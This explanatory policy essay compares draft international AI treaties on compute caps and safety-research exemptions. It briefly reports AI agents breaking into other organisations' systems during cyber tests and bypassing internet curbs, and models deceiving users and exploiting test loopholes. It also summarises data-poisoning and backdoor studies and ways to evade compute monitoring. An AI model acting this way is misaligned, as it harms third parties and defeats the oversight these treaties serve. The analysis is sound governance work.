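A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting eased in April, but no negotiated limits followed. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. An IAEA report of 13 November put the missing lower-enriched uranium at 8,599.6 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With the 60 per cent material included, the total is more than 40 times what the old cap allowed.

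The IAEA cannot confirm whether Iran has stopped enrichment research, how many centrifuges it has or the exact location of its newest enrichment plant, near Isfahan, according to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026). At the board's meeting that month, Iran, Russia and China said full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats against Iran had ended, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reported. The next day, the United States and the three European governments demanded that inspectors return. Since February, inspectors have verified material on site only at the Bushehr power plant.

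## How draft AI agreements limit compute and exempt research

No treaty limiting the scale of AI training is in force. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several, and most set their limits in compute, the amount of computation a training run uses. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and the compute comes from expensive chips that few companies make, so inspectors could count the chips. Some drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

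### A global cap

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote one of the first complete drafts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It proposed two compute thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, member states would prohibit all civilian and military AI systems.

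The upper ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would apply to existing models. By most estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so members would have had to switch it off. A separate clause bans AI at or above human level, however little compute it takes.

Miotti's draft treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and quicker to process. The treaty has no rule for converting between these formats, so a government could argue that 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers were well under the cap.

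The general obligations in Miotti's treaty make no exception for research. But the treaty would commit members to negotiating an international agency that would research "highly powerful" AI systems to learn how to control them. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. It could hardly gather such evidence without studying systems near or above the cap, but the treaty doesn't specify whether it may train them. The ban binds states, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover an international agency. But the state hosting the agency's data centre would still have promised to prohibit development above the cap.

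Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. Miotti expected them to lower it over time as algorithms improved. These provisions do not specify how much computing the agency itself could use.

### One exempt laboratory

A related proposal from the same year would allow only one body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), to train models above the cap. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.) *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this proposal alongside others. The table gives the thresholds it reports, including those of Tolga Bilge, whose draft treaty includes a similar laboratory, and PauseAI, a campaign group.

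| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 10^21 | Developers must follow safeguards |
| | 10^24 | Ban |
| MAGIC | 10^24 | Only the consortium may develop models |
| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 | Only a joint safety laboratory may develop models |
| | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban for everyone |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | Firms need a licence |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Development depends on safety tests |

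A single exempt laboratory would remove the pressure on companies and governments to train a dangerous model before a rival does. It would also be easier to guard against theft and for other governments to monitor, and it could attract experts the treaty's overseers would need.

The main objection is that, if the worry is losing control of a very capable model, a training run is equally dangerous whether a company or the United Nations conducts it. A later draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reflects much the same view. It states that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body".

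The objection applies more strongly to accidents caused by ignorance than to those caused by haste. A consortium would have the same gaps in its knowledge as everyone else, but a laboratory with no competitors could stop for a year when something looked wrong, which a company in a race might not do. The dispute is therefore partly about which cause matters more. It is also partly about timing, since the institute lists a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting its own ban.

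Bilge's proposed laboratory has the only exemption in this group with a numerical ceiling. It would have sole use of the range from 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 250-fold span, and nobody could exceed the upper limit. The ceiling partly answers the objection, because above it the treaty would not rely on the laboratory being more careful than others. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement but defined its limits by levels of risk, "tolerable" and "unacceptable". These limits are a standard rather than a rule, because the laboratory could go as far as its judges thought safe.

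### A threshold that triggers audits

Scholefield and colleagues instead recommended a conditional AI safety treaty, with no fixed cap on compute and no exemption for an international institute. If a developer crossed a threshold, government AI safety institutes would audit it and test its model at intervals during development. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. If an institute decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make sure that development paused.

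This resembles the declaration thresholds in the chemical treaty, although here the inspectors could stop the activity. The proposal doesn't give a number, which the safety institutes would choose and revise. The institutes would also decide how to count compute, including whether to count compute used after pre-training.

This treaty bans no training run in advance, so in principle safety researchers would not need an exemption. In practice, they would depend on the auditors. If a laboratory deliberately trained a large model to deceive people in order to study how to detect deception, an audit would find the behaviour that auditors look for, and the treaty has no rule for considering the laboratory's purpose.

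The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Experts disagree about how to respond. Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous before they can stop it, while Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to prove that it is safe. The conditional treaty leans towards the second approach, because an institute would have to be convinced that the risk is acceptable. A researcher could then lose permission because no test can show that the risk is acceptable.

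### MIRI's thresholds

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of AI capabilities, potentially for decades. It bans the development of superintelligence by any means, so a small training run would be unlawful if that were its aim. It also sets numerical limits on training runs.

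| Size of run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval |
| Above 10^22 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^23, for post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The draft counts both the actual number of operations in each run and the equivalent in 16-bit operations, and applies the higher figure. This closes the gap in Miotti's definition, because a developer who switched to 8-bit numbers would still have to count every operation.

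The drafters present the numbers as best guesses. They put the upper limit a little below the compute of leading models in August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They thought models below it would not be dangerous with current algorithms and wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They cite the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests as a precedent. They chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. None of these reasons concerns how much compute safety research needs.

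Safety researchers would probably notice the post-training limit most. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many of which anyone could download. The drafters did not think governments could stop people from using these models, so they tried to limit how much people could change them. A researcher testing whether extra training makes an existing model more honest would have to stay under 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model.

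Besides giving notice, a developer planning a run between the lower threshold and the relevant ban must submit its training code and an estimate of the compute, and must give the coalition's technical body supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing on site. An American university that wanted to train a small model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP for a safety study would therefore need Chinese approval. The inspectors would also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which is a problem for researchers who want to test new methods.

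The draft also includes an unusual rule of evidence, under which any AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A laboratory that ran 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission therefore could not defend itself by saying that it was studying safety, whereas Japan could at least try to explain the size of its whale catch to the judges.

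### Sixteen chips

MIRI's draft also limits where people may keep chips. Chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be kept in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, repeats the limits and compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The drafters chose the number to fit the limits on training. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. If 16 of them run at half their maximum speed, which the drafters consider optimistic, together they perform

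16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At that rate they need about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years. The same calculation gives the following times for other clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
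| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

A laboratory with 16 chips could reach the reporting threshold in a week, but would have to run them for two years to break the ban on new models. It could break the ban on large post-training runs in about ten weeks. Doing so with undeclared chips would be quite practical, unlike breaking the ban on new models, so the draft has to rely on the law and informants more than on cluster size to enforce the post-training ban.

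The same laboratory could carry out 50 separate runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each year without reporting any of them, because the limits apply to single runs and the draft sets no annual total for a laboratory or a country. The draft does prohibit owners from dividing a large cluster to get under the threshold of 16, moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring, or connecting small clusters so that they work together. The governing council may also limit how many AI chips factories make each year, a flow limit on equipment meant to prevent a quick breakout.

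The drafters considered a limit below 16 chips, such as eight, but smaller clusters are harder to detect. They expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

### The carve-out clause

Article IV(4) is the closest the MIRI draft comes to a research exemption. It lets the coalition's technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carveout may allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, and may create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

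The clause sets no upper limit on compute for exempted runs, so once the technical body grants a carve-out, a run could in principle be ten or a thousand times the general limit. Unlike the chemical treaty, the clause also has no proportionality test, so a researcher doesn't have to show that a smaller run would be inadequate. The body could impose such conditions, since it may refuse a carve-out altogether, but the text doesn't require it to.

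Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to study how deception develops during training. The clause lists safety evaluations, which usually means testing existing models, but not safety research in general, so the laboratory would probably have to apply under the heading of other activities. The Director-General would then need to judge that the run was safe. It is hard to see how the Director-General could approve a large general-purpose model in advance, since the draft's stated reason for limiting compute is that no one can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before it is trained. The judgement is easier for a driving system or a medical tool, because a model that learns only from road footage, for example, is unlikely to acquire dangerous general abilities. The clause therefore seems better suited to those uses than to safety research on powerful models.

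It is also unclear how Article IV(4) relates to the post-training limit. The article refers to runs above 10^24 FLOP and to runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but not to the separate ban on post-training above 10^23. A safety team that retrained an existing model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would break that ban, even though the run falls in the range where a carve-out can create a presumption of approval. The clause's broad opening words would probably allow the technical body to permit the run, but the clause should make this explicit.

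The governing council can veto any carve-out. Its first members are the United States and China, and either can block a decision alone. This veto may be the most effective limit in practice, because neither country would want the other to train a much larger model in the name of safety research. The veto might also block useful research for reasons unrelated to safety.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It also set no maximum amount for carve-outs, but each one needed a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so ten members had to support it and no single country could block it. The later procedure requires no votes in favor, but a single objection blocks a carve-out. The later version also made ordinary runs harder to approve. Developers could previously go ahead with a run in the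 middle band if the agency had not replied within 30 days, but now they need written consent from both inspectors.

MIRI's summary describes the carve-outs as covering specialised runs "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". This is more restrictive than the article, which doesn't limit them to narrow systems. The summary is informal, but it suggests that MIRI does not see the clause as a way to train large general models.

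### Which safety research stays open

A cap on training compute alone would not stop AI from advancing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability threefold each year. They therefore added Article VIII, which restricts some research regardless of how much compute it uses.

The article covers only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four types:

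- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute needed
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "banned" work, which they must prevent. The article expressly permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

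Neither Article VIII nor its notes exempt safety research, so it is allowed only where it falls outside the four restricted types, though much of it probably does. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can often use existing models with little or no further training. Testing models for dangerous abilities could also continue, and prompting an existing model does not count as a method of training it. Researchers could run old models on monitored chips, although the technical body might restrict the connections between chips to prevent training, which would hamper projects that need to both run and train models.

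Research on training methods is harder to classify because a technique that makes a model follow its developers' intentions more reliably often makes it more useful too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to turn a raw model into a product. Under Article VIII, the division would have to decide whether a new method of this kind raises capabilities "significantly". The notes to the article are stricter than the article itself, describing a ban on all research that might increase AI capabilities or make training more efficient, including improvements to post-training.

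The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricted any improvement to the methods behind leading models that raised capabilities or efficiency, as well as all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The November version restricts such improvements only if the increase is significant, which leaves more room for safety methods with modest side effects. But the earlier draft invited members to make voluntary contributions for alignment and interpretability research, and the November version's budget clause omits that invitation.

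The plan depends heavily on safety research, because the drafters suggest that governments could end the halt once alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving such problems. A named exemption for this research would call for caution, since almost any company could describe its work as safety research. But the draft already relies on officials to decide which research is restricted and which runs are safe, so it could also let them recognise safety research as a category without making approval automatic.

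### Exemptions by purpose alone

The European Union's AI Act, which is already law, exempts research without setting a quantity limit. The Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, but its research exclusions in Article 2 don't refer to that threshold. One excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other excludes research, testing and development on AI before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

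Under that wording, a model intended only for research is outside the Act whether its developer used 10^20 FLOP or 10^27. This is reasonable for a law mainly about products, since a model that nobody sells or uses outside the laboratory poses little risk to customers. It would suit the MIRI draft poorly, because that draft is meant to guard against what a model might do before anyone releases it.

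The training pauses of 2026 also distinguished between kinds of work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI extended its pause to other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

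None of these pauses seems to have had a numerical compute limit. OpenAI's "largest" run was defined by size, but only relative to its other plans. A company pausing its own work has less need for a number, because it knows what each project is for and does not have to prove it to a rival. But outsiders could not easily check whether a project that continued was actually permitted.

The pauses also show a difficulty with exempting work on the grounds that its purpose is safety. Both companies stopped some evaluations after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during cyber tests earlier in the year. Article IV(4) gives safety evaluations as its first example of a possible carve-out and groups them with activities that the Director-General considers safe.

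## Whether a compute limit could bound AI safety research

The carve-out in MIRI's draft lets officials approve research runs of any size. A drafter who wanted to bound it could copy the chemical treaty and add a number. Safety researchers could then exceed the general limits on training, but never use more than a stated amount of compute. The case for such a number rests on four premises:

1. Useful safety research fits under some amount of compute.
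2. The amount of compute tracks the danger.
3. Inspectors can count it.
4. Inspectors can catch anyone who splits a large project into small ones.

A compute limit blocks work that the exemption was meant to protect if safety research needs more compute than the limit allows, and it permits something dangerous if any of the other premises is false.

### How much compute safety researchers use

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

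FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and the training program uses about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. The formula gives a fair estimate of what published safety studies used.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether AI models behave badly partly because their training text is full of stories about AI behaving badly. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems act against people's wishes. Another had the same share of documents in which AI systems behave well. On questions that offered a good and a bad course of action, the ordinary model chose the bad one 45 per cent of the time, compared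 with 51 per cent for the model trained on bad examples and 9 per cent for the model trained on good ones. On questions that the added documents did not cover, the bad examples made no difference, but the good ones still greatly reduced bad choices.

Each version trained on 550 billion tokens, so a run took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That exceeds the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft would require approval, but is less than a fortieth of the level it would ban. Each run also took about 20,000 H100-hours, or 52 days on a cluster of 16 H100s. At the speed MIRI's drafters assumed, the same cluster would have finished in 17 days, so real laboratories may approach the thresholds about a third as fast as the drafters expected.

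*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers must plant more documents in the training text to poison larger models, which required training models of many sizes. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would be impractical for very large models. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 planted documents were enough at every size. Only the nine largest models took more than 10^22 FLOP each to train. They took about 2 × 10^22 each, and together used nearly three quarters of the total compute.

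Other safety work mostly involves running models that already exist. An interpretability researcher might record what happens inside a model while it processes a large collection of text. Supporters of automated alignment research want AI systems to do much of the research, which also means running a trained model, possibly in thousands of copies. The table compares these uses. The last row is for a hypothetical 1,000 H100s running at half speed for a year.

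| Work | Operations | Training or running? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a billion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model | 2 × 10^20 | Running |
| Retraining only the last tenth of one of Tice's models | 2 × 10^21 | Training |
| One full model in Tice's study | 2.3 × 10^22 | Training |
| All 72 models in the main poisoning study | 2.5 × 10^23 | Training |
| Automated researchers on 1,000 H100s | 3 × 10^25 | Running |

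A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would have allowed every training run in both studies. This is only limited evidence that the cap would leave safety research unhindered, because most safety researchers could not have afforded larger runs. Their published work reflects the chips they had, and they may have dropped or never proposed questions that needed more.

A more serious problem is that research on making AI more capable fits under the same cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 technical advances that went into two leading open models. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a cap of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current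 language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/570 of the compute used in a single run by Tice's team.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. Among advances that used a significant amount of compute, the amount has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft, and his finding supports the draft's ban on some research. But even if his estimates were off by a factor of ten, no compute cap could allow useful safety research while blocking major capability advances, because a single useful safety experiment can take more compute than a major capability advance did.

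### Whether the work needs frontier models

People disagree about whether safety researchers can learn what they need from models much less capable than the best models of the day.

One argument for using larger models in safety research is that only capable models can show some kinds of dangerous behaviour. For example, a model that can't carry out a plan over several weeks can't be used to test whether a training method stops models from hiding such plans. A safety method that works on one generation of models may also fail on the next, and researchers may find this out only by trying it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, adds that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, either for experiments in advance or for monitoring models while they work. Supporters of automated alignment research also have a reason to use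 larger models, because they want the most capable AI researchers they can get.

Scher and colleagues doubt that automated safety research can be relied on. Early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and systems strong enough to solve them may be too dangerous to build or trust. They also note that current models deceive users and exploit loopholes in tests, although their developers try to prevent it. Researchers therefore have real failures to study now. Because the draft leaves existing models in use, researchers could still study today's most capable models under a cap on new training. They could not train such a model differently to see how the results would change, or study a stronger one.

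The main question is whether people can safely get useful work out of models that are stronger than today's but not yet superintelligent. If they can, a low cap delays safety research along with everything else, but if they can't, a higher cap mostly adds danger. The time available for safety research matters in either case. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AI systems did most of the alignment work, it would still matter how long they had to do it.

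Most published safety research therefore seems to fit under a compute cap, but experiments on how frontier models acquire their behaviour in training probably do not, and those could be the most important.

### What a fixed cap buys as algorithms improve

A given amount of compute trains a better model every year because researchers find better algorithms and data, whereas a gram of sarin is as poisonous now as it was when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

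Estimates vary widely on how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a 2024 estimate of twofold to sixfold a year. Most discussions of compute caps, including MIRI's, assume threefold. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached similar scores and finds yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers consider this method quite unreliable.

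The next table applies some of these rates to a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, so the last column shows roughly when a lawful run would match today's largest.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP buys after five years, in today's terms | Time until it buys what 10^26 buys now |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
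| 6-fold | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 2 years |
| 60-fold | Not a sensible forecast | Just over a year |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, after five years a developer could train a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today without exceeding the cap. The faster rates may well not last, but a treaty could take several years to negotiate, and even two years of tenfold improvement would close the gap between the cap and today's frontier.

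Algorithmic efficiency may improve more slowly for small training runs. Using experiments with small models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of new methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, or about 1.35-fold a year. The usual estimate for the same decade is 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. If new methods mostly help large runs, it will take longer before a home computer can train something dangerous. But 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than MIRI's cap, and runs near the cap may improve at something closer to the faster rate.

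The same study attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design to transformers. Such jumps are a problem for a treaty because a cap could be reasonable one month and much too high the next. To deal with this, MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change.

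Compute is still a useful measure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that the largest gains in capability seem to come from advances that themselves depend on large amounts of compute. But nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls its 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that this is too little to train superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty takes effect. There is also little agreement on where to set a limit. Of the eight proposals surveyed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four specify a ceiling on training, and the ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

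The obvious response for a research exemption is to lower the cap every year. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap that started at 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to allow the same capability, which is less than a fifth of what Tice's team used for one model. Researchers studying models of a given ability would be unaffected, because better algorithms would let them train those models with less compute. Researchers studying how behaviour changes with the number of parameters would lose most of their range.

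The other response is to stop the algorithms from improving so that the cap can stay where it is, as MIRI's draft tries to do with its research restrictions.

### What a training count misses

Inspectors know roughly how fast each type of chip runs, so they can check a declared training run against the number of chips used and the days it took. A count of training compute still leaves out several things that make a model more capable.

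The largest omission is inference, which means running a model after its training. Newer models do better on hard problems when they use more computation on each answer, so two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do. The automated researchers in the earlier table would perform 3 × 10^25 operations a year, 30 times MIRI's cap, but none of them would count toward it. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether thresholds should include inference and post-training.

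Inference can also replace some training. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains some of the larger one's ability without using the compute that produced it. Tice's team used existing models to write about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents. If a model with 32 billion parameters had written all of them, that would have taken about 7 × 10^20 operations, only 3 per cent of a training run, yet the documents changed the models' behaviour a great deal. A treaty could count the larger model's compute towards the distilled model's total, but then almost any model that learned from a frontier model would immediately break the cap, including small ones that safety researchers make for convenience.

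Some drafters would limit computing speed as well as total compute. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set ceilings of 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, about what 10,000 and 100,000 H100s can do with 16-bit numbers. A speed limit can apply to inference as well as training, and it restricts breakout much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on reactor vessels do. But ceilings this high would hardly restrict research, since the 1,000 chips in the earlier example are far below them.

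Inspectors would also have to tell training from inference on the same chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes one method, which is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model requires the groups to exchange updates constantly, while inference needs little communication. Another is for the owner to record what the chips did, so that inspectors can repeat a small sample of the work elsewhere and check that the results match. Scher calls this research early-stage and is unsure whether slow connections would still work if training across scattered chips improved.

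Scher's plan also assumes that nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. If someone had, running it would be dangerous, and a treaty would need to control inference as tightly as training. A research allowance that counted only training would then limit the less important use of compute.

### Splitting a run, a programme and a cluster

A hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP add up to 10^24, but it matters a great deal how they are connected.

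A laboratory could train a hundred small models without producing a large one, just as small nuclear tests don't add up to a big one. But the laboratory would gain knowledge, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that small experiments can yield a lot of it. Automated researchers would make it easier to run many such experiments, because the number would no longer depend on how many people had time to run them.

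If the laboratory trains one model, saves it, and resumes training 99 times, it ends up with a single model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft defines a training run as "any computational process" that optimises an AI's parameters, so an inspector could treat the whole series as one run. But the draft does not expressly add up successive runs on the same model, and the laboratory would not have to report a run that stayed just under 10^22 FLOP. Drafters could close the gap by counting the compute used to train any earlier model toward the total of each model built from it. Models that predate the treaty would need separate treatment, since many would start above the limit.

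A laboratory can also split one run among many small clusters that nobody monitors. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), MIRI acknowledged that the draft had not dealt with this threat adequately. The draft already banned such networks, but an evader could keep each cluster below the computing speed of 16 H100s and, if one was found, deny that it was part of a network. MIRI has now added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. According to its simulations, this nearly doubles the evader's cost and requires five times as many clusters. MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale run to need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it.

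That argument is persuasive for frontier-scale runs, but much less so for runs just over the research cap. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month even if slow connections wasted three quarters of their computing capacity. The chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, and the project might involve a few dozen people.

A yearly national budget would prevent some of this splitting. If a country could use no more than 10^25 FLOP a year for safety research, it would gain nothing by dividing a project among runs or laboratories. The chemical treaty's one-tonne limit works the same way. Barnett describes a version for individual laboratories, in which chips could count and enforce an allowance such as 10^21 FLOP a month, and the allowance might be renewed only after an audit.

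A budget has two weaknesses that a cap per run does not. A government could use the whole budget to train one model with ten times the compute the cap would allow. Inspectors would also have to count every small run. A single cluster of 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at MIRI's assumed speed, so 20 unmonitored clusters could use up the entire budget. Drafters would need both limits, and would have to either extend reporting to small clusters or accept that the budget covers only declared work.

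### A scaling study under four rules

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether safety training becomes less effective as models grow. It plants a hidden fault in each model, such as deceiving users when a certain phrase appears, and measures how much safety training it takes to remove the fault. It trains five sizes of model, each with four times the compute of the last, and trains each size three times because results vary by chance. If the laboratory uses 20 tokens per parameter, as the poisoning study did, four times the compute means twice as many parameters.

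| Parameters | FLOP for one run | FLOP for three runs | Share of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| 18 billion | 4 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1% |
| 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| 73 billion | 6.4 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 19% |
| 146 billion | 2.56 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 75% |

The study uses about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in total. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so the study would cost roughly ten million. Only the largest size exceeds 10^24 FLOP.

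A purpose test would allow the whole study, and even one ten times bigger, because the laboratory's aim is plainly safety. But companies also train models in a series of sizes to predict how capable a much larger one would be, and this study would give them that information as a by-product. A company that mainly wanted the prediction could submit an identical plan.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would block three of the study's fifteen runs, which use three quarters of its compute. The remaining models would cover a 64-fold range of compute instead of a 256-fold one. This assumes that each run is counted separately, but MIRI's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers train many versions of a model with different settings. An inspector who considered the study such a search could count all fifteen runs as one, which would use ten times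 the compute the cap allows.

The study would exceed a national budget of 10^25 FLOP a year by about 2 per cent. The laboratory could comply by dropping one run of the second-largest size or by postponing its last run to 1 January, but neither change would make the research safer. The trimmed study would also leave almost none of the budget for other laboratories in the country. Under a budget of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the original study would fit in January but might not in November, depending on how much compute others had already used that year.

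A sample-size review asks whether the study's aim requires these fifteen runs. Suppose the aim is to measure a steady trend, with the fault getting harder to remove by about the same amount at each step in size. If results are equally noisy at every size, the margin of error on the trend is proportional to

1 / √S

where S adds up, over all the runs, the squared distance between each run's size and the average size, counted in steps. The reviewers could then compare some alternatives, much as the whaling judges' table compared six-year and twelve-year studies.

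| Design | Runs | Total FLOP | S | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sizes, three runs each | 15 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 30 | As planned |
| Four smaller sizes, three runs each | 12 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 15 | 41% wider |
| Four smaller sizes, six runs each | 24 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 30 | As planned |
| Five sizes, but only one run of the largest | 13 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 20.8 | 20% wider |

The plan is hard to defend if the laboratory wants to measure a steady trend. Six runs of each of the four smaller sizes would measure it equally well with half the compute, and no run would exceed 10^24. But if the laboratory wants to know whether the fault suddenly becomes impossible to remove above a certain size, it can't find out from more small runs, so the reviewers would have to allow the largest size. They could reasonably ask why the largest size needs three runs, since the smaller sizes already show how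 much results vary by chance.

This review gives more sensible results than the other rules because only the reviewers consider what the laboratory is trying to find out. But like the whaling judges, they take the aim as given, so a laboratory that wanted to own a 146-billion-parameter model would choose an aim that requires one. None of the four rules tests whether the largest model would be dangerous. A treaty would have to address that separately, perhaps by allowing the largest runs only at one declared site, as the chemical treaty does for the largest production it permits.

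### The model that remains

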